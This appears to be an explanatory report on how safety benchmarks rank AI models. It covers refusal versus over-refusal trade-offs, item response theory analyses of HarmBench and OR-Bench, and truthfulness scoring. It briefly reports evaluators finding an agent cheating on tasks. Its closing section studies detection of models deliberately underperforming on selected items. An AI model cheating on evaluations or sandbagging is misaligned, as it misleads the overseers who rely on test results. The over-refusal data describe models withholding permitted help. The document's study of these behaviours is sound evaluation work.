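Expert judgement can catch failures unrelated to the skill being tested. AISI's staff noticed where Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower, and METR's reviewers found the faulty tasks and the cheating. Experts are less reliable at questioning assumptions they share, such as the belief that agents will always do worse in real work than on software benchmarks.

Evaluators can rely less on that belief if they study the danger more directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used inside access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration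 to AI, though with wide uncertainty. The twofold figure isn't directly comparable with METR's tenfold limit, which concerned how much faster researchers work with AI than without it.

Even this result depends on stand-in tasks, because the twofold figure describes progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. If models ranked differently on those benchmarks than in real research, the figure could mislead. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over judging one model at its public release, at least for risks from misaligned AI. But outsiders can check much less of such an assessment than of a benchmark. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

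## What reversals do to scores for refusal and truthfulness

Benchmarks of safe behaviour test what a model tends to do rather than how much it can do. A model passes an item by giving the response the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering truthfully. Fewer models pass a harder item, but passing it doesn't necessarily take more skill. For example, WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct answer as unsafe, so the hardest items are the ones most models answer correctly.

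Some of the benchmarks Spagliardi and colleagues studied are very easy for most of the models they tested. On Anthropic Red Team, 1,000 items in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. The item response model spreads these 67 over almost five units of ability. But a model that scored 99.9% failed one item, and the ability estimates rank the models almost exactly as raw scores do. The wider scale is therefore little help in deciding which of two near-perfect models is safer.

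### Why refusing more is not always safer

A program that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. It would also be useless, and could do harm by withholding medical or safety advice. Some benchmarks therefore measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On these benchmarks, the harder items are harmless requests that more models refuse.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. The table converts its error rates for five models on one benchmark, OR-Bench, into rates of good behaviour.

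| Model | Harmful requests: no unsafe answer | Harmless requests: no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 100.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.7% | 88.9% |
| Airavata-7B | 88.3% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 70.3% | 99.7% |

Llama scores 29.4 points higher than DeepSeek on the harmful requests and 10.9 points lower on the harmless ones, so its total is higher only if more than 10.9/(29.4 + 10.9), or 27%, of the requests are harmful. If half are harmful, Llama scores about 94% and DeepSeek about 85%. If a fifth are harmful, DeepSeek scores about 94% and Llama about 91%. Qwen scores higher than Llama on both kinds of request, so it also scores higher on any mix of them.

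Airavata refuses over 40% of harmless requests but still gives unsafe answers to nearly 12% of harmful ones, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model refuses the right requests. The figures for harmful requests are less certain, because the two language models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about which answers were harmful.

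### Strictness and discernment

Models can differ in how readily they refuse and in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses a request when the request's apparent harm exceeds a cut-off. Apparent harm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones.

A strict model with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses 93% of harmful requests and answers 69% of harmless ones. A lenient model with a cut-off of 1.5 refuses 69% and answers 93%. Both are equally good at telling the two kinds apart, so which one ranks higher depends on whether the test contains more harmful or more harmless requests. A more discerning model, for which harmful requests average 3, can use the cut-off of 1.5 to refuse 93% of harmful requests and answer 93% of harmless ones.

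If models differ mainly in strictness, those that do better on harmful requests should do worse on harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found this pattern. Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated at −0.77 to −0.67 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. If abilities are normally distributed, about three quarters of model pairs rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that earlier studies found the same tendency.

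Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03). With 21 models, the 95% interval is about −0.46 to 0.41, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The choice of models might explain it, because a few models that do badly on both kinds of request, such as Airavata, raise the correlation. The trade-off is therefore common but avoidable, as Qwen does well on both.

Changing a model's instructions can also change its strictness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results with and without the instructions that the company adds on claude.ai, its consumer site.

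| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests: without, with | Refusals of harmless requests: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46%, 98.79% | 0.35%, 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94%, 98.51% | 0.01%, 0.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65%, 99.20% | 0.59%, 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34%, 98.54% | 0.09%, 0.47% |

With the instructions, all four models handled harmful requests better but refused more harmless ones. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Sonnet 5 on harmful requests without the instructions and lower with the instructions, and both gaps are more than three times their combined margins of error. Some of the change may come from thinking settings, which differ between the two conditions for some models. Either way, which of these two models handles harmful requests better depends on how people use them.

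### How an average hides the trade-off

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated each model's ability on each of its eight benchmarks, then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explains 47% of the variance in ability, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The paper calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

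The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. When the researchers fitted the individual items directly, one of their criteria favoured two factors. The third factor, contextual harm, rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by matching text against set phrases, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. A benchmark's description doesn't reliably indicate which factor it belongs to. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but groups with TruthfulQA, which tests truthful answers.

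The way scores are averaged can also reverse a ranking. The suite has five benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, with 2,732 usable items, and one that tests over-refusal of harmless requests, with 1,318. Suppose a strict model leads a lenient one by 5 points on every harmful-request benchmark and trails it by 15 on the over-refusal benchmark. The strict model comes out ahead only if harmful requests get more than 75% of the weight. They get 83% if the six benchmarks count equally, so the strict model wins, but 67% if every item counts equally, so the lenient model wins.

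Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench makes the total more consistent. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the correlation with the full ranking rises from 0.79 to 0.96. But the new total measures how strict a model is, so a higher value isn't better. The researchers recommend reporting separate abilities and justifying the weights in any total, which would let readers choose a mix that suits their use.

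### What HarmBench measures

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages scores from five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four that might measure one construct, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. An answer passed only if both language-model judges gave it full marks. Three of the four benchmarks had average pass rates between 92% and 94% across 81 models, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

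The 398 HarmBench items in the analysis consist of 199 direct requests, 99 requests with added context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers fitted several statistical models to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. They measured prediction error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual result. Lower values are better, and predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give about 0.63.

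| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One ability, three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one per subject | 0.255 |

The fairest comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The 0.470 makes a single ability look weaker than it is. The Rasch model fit the training answers better than the two-parameter model, which should not happen because Rasch is a special case of that model, so the fitting procedure probably failed to find a good two-parameter solution. The three-ability model still beat the best one-ability model in all five random splits of the data.

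Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with ability on requests with context, but only at 0.451 with ability on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that success on copyright items depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that can't recite a protected text may pass without judging the request harmful. If abilities are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.451 means about 35% of model pairs rank in opposite orders on direct and copyright requests.

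With the copyright items removed, modeling a separate ability for each of the other two types reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. That comparison used the one-ability, two-parameter model that had fitted the full set poorly, so it may overstate even this gain. There is strong evidence against using a single score for all of HarmBench, but weaker evidence that the remaining items measure two separate kinds of refusal.

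Zhang, Patel and colleagues found in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) that refusal was mostly one-dimensional on MultiJail, a test in ten languages. The leading dimension was 7.4 times as strong as the next, above their threshold of 3 for using a single scale. On XSafety, another test, the ratio was only 3.3. Smaller dimensions can exist alongside a dominant one, so these results don't contradict the HarmBench audit.

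But even on MultiJail, which version of the test was harder depended on the model. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in languages with little training data, so it would be wrong to label English the easy version for them. These 22 included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Other configurations showed the opposite pattern.

### Why most developer differences disappear

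Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 13 of the 398 items when they matched the models on a single ability, but only one when they matched them separately within direct, contextual and copyright requests.

A difference between types of request can produce this result, much as a strength in algebra can look like DIF on algebra items. If one developer's models are better at copyright requests and another's at direct requests, each type will seem to favour the developer that is better at it when models are matched on total score. Matching on the score within each type accounts for those strengths and removes both differences. Which developer ranks higher overall can then depend on how many copyright items the test contains.

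The differences may not have disappeared as completely as the fall from 13 to 1 suggests. The cut-off was strict enough that, if there were no real differences, there would be only a 5% chance of any flags. With a looser cut-off for each item, flags fell from 94 to 50, while about 20 would be expected by chance. Matching models within a narrow set of items can also hide real differences, because the same items determine the ability estimates. When the researchers matched models by subject, two flags remained among the cybercrime items.

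### Did models keep their order on harder requests?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives scores for four models on standard requests and on an experimental, harder set. The table uses the English results because the harder set was only in English. Higher percentages are better for harmful requests, and lower percentages are better for harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests, harmless response: standard, harder | Harmless requests, refused: standard, harder |
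|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48%, 99.28% | 0.22%, 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11%, 99.18% | 0.37%, 0.04% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00%, 98.62% | 0.04%, 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60%, 98.40% | 0.04%, 8.50% |

On harmful requests, all six pairs of models kept their order when the models did not use extended thinking. The only reversal occurs with extended thinking, where Haiku leads Sonnet by 0.42 points on the standard set, which covers seven languages, and trails it by 0.16 on the harder one. The margins of error on the harder set just touch, so this reversal is not well established.

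The ranking of models by how often they refused harmless requests almost completely reversed between the standard and harder sets. Haiku and Sonnet tied on the standard set, and the other five pairs all switched order. Chance can't explain the largest reversal, which was between Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Across all languages, Sonnet refused 0.09% (±0.02 points) of the standard requests and Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% (±0.07 points). On the harder set, Sonnet refused about 200 times as often as Opus 4.6.

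The standard set includes requests about explosives, which Opus 4.6 treated more cautiously than other subjects, and the harder set leaves them out. This could explain some of Opus 4.6's disadvantage on the standard set, but not Sonnet's many refusals on the harder one. Anthropic attributes those refusals to Sonnet treating the framing of the harder requests as suspicious. The harder set therefore seems to test a separate skill, recognising a harmless question however it is framed. It was harder for only three of the four models, since Opus 4.6 refused less often on it than on the standard set.

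A company that chose Sonnet for its near-zero refusal rate on the standard set could find that the model refused about one in twelve harmless requests of the other kind. The company could not have predicted this from the scores on harmful requests, because those barely changed.

A model can also rank differently on single requests than in longer conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several turns.

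### True answers and false claims

Refusal scores are a poor guide to truthfulness. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the refusal and truthfulness factors had a correlation of only 0.01. Ability on one refusal benchmark, AHB, had a correlation of −0.56 with ability on TruthfulQA. Under the same assumption of normally distributed abilities, about 69% of pairs of models would rank in opposite orders on those two tests. Adding truthfulness items to a refusal test can therefore change how models rank even if the new items are no harder.

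The ranking also depends on whether a benchmark counts true answers or penalises false ones. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, but slightly more likely to make false factual claims. This can happen if Opus 5 attempts questions that Opus 4.8 declines to answer.

Suppose model A always answers, while model B declines when its confidence is low. A benchmark's score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

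| Model | Easy: right, wrong, declined | Easy: net score | Hard: right, wrong, declined | Hard: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92%, 8%, 0% | 84 | 30%, 70%, 0% | −40 |
| B | 85%, 5%, 10% | 80 | 25%, 10%, 65% | 15 |

At both levels, A gives more right answers and B makes fewer false claims, but the net score puts A ahead on the easy questions and B ahead on the hard ones. Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately would show that the reversal comes from A's guessing.

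### Models that fail easy items and pass hard ones

A total score can also hide an unusual pattern within one model's answers. Person-fit statistics measure how well that pattern agrees with the model's estimated ability. A common one starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

l = Σ [u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P)]

where u is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the predicted chance of a pass. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives a score called l_z. A strongly negative score means that the pattern is unlikely for a model of that ability.

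Suppose a test has ten easy items with a predicted pass rate of 90% and ten hard ones with a predicted pass rate of 10%. A model that passes nine easy items and one hard one matches the prediction exactly, so its l_z is 0. A model that passes six easy items and four hard ones also passes ten in total, so it has the same estimated ability in the Rasch model, but its l_z is about −4.5.

This pattern could mean that a model is deliberately underperforming on some items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the statistic on models instructed to change their behaviour. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it flagged at least 80% of runs in which the models did so on selected items, but only about a third of runs in which they did so on every item.

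An honest model with uneven skills can produce the same pattern. If it is strict about one subject and lenient about another, it may fail items that most models pass and pass items that most models fail. A habit that affects only some requests, such as Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of certain framings, can have the same effect. Such unevenness fits a single ability scale poorly, whatever its cause.

False alarms also outnumber real cases if deliberate underperformance is rare. If 10 of 1,000 models deliberately underperform on selected items, and the statistic has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, it would flag 8 of them along with 99 models that don't. An evaluator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to examine the unexpected failures. If they all concern one subject or format, testing the model on new items of that kind would show whether the weakness is consistent,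 though a consistent weakness could still be deliberate.
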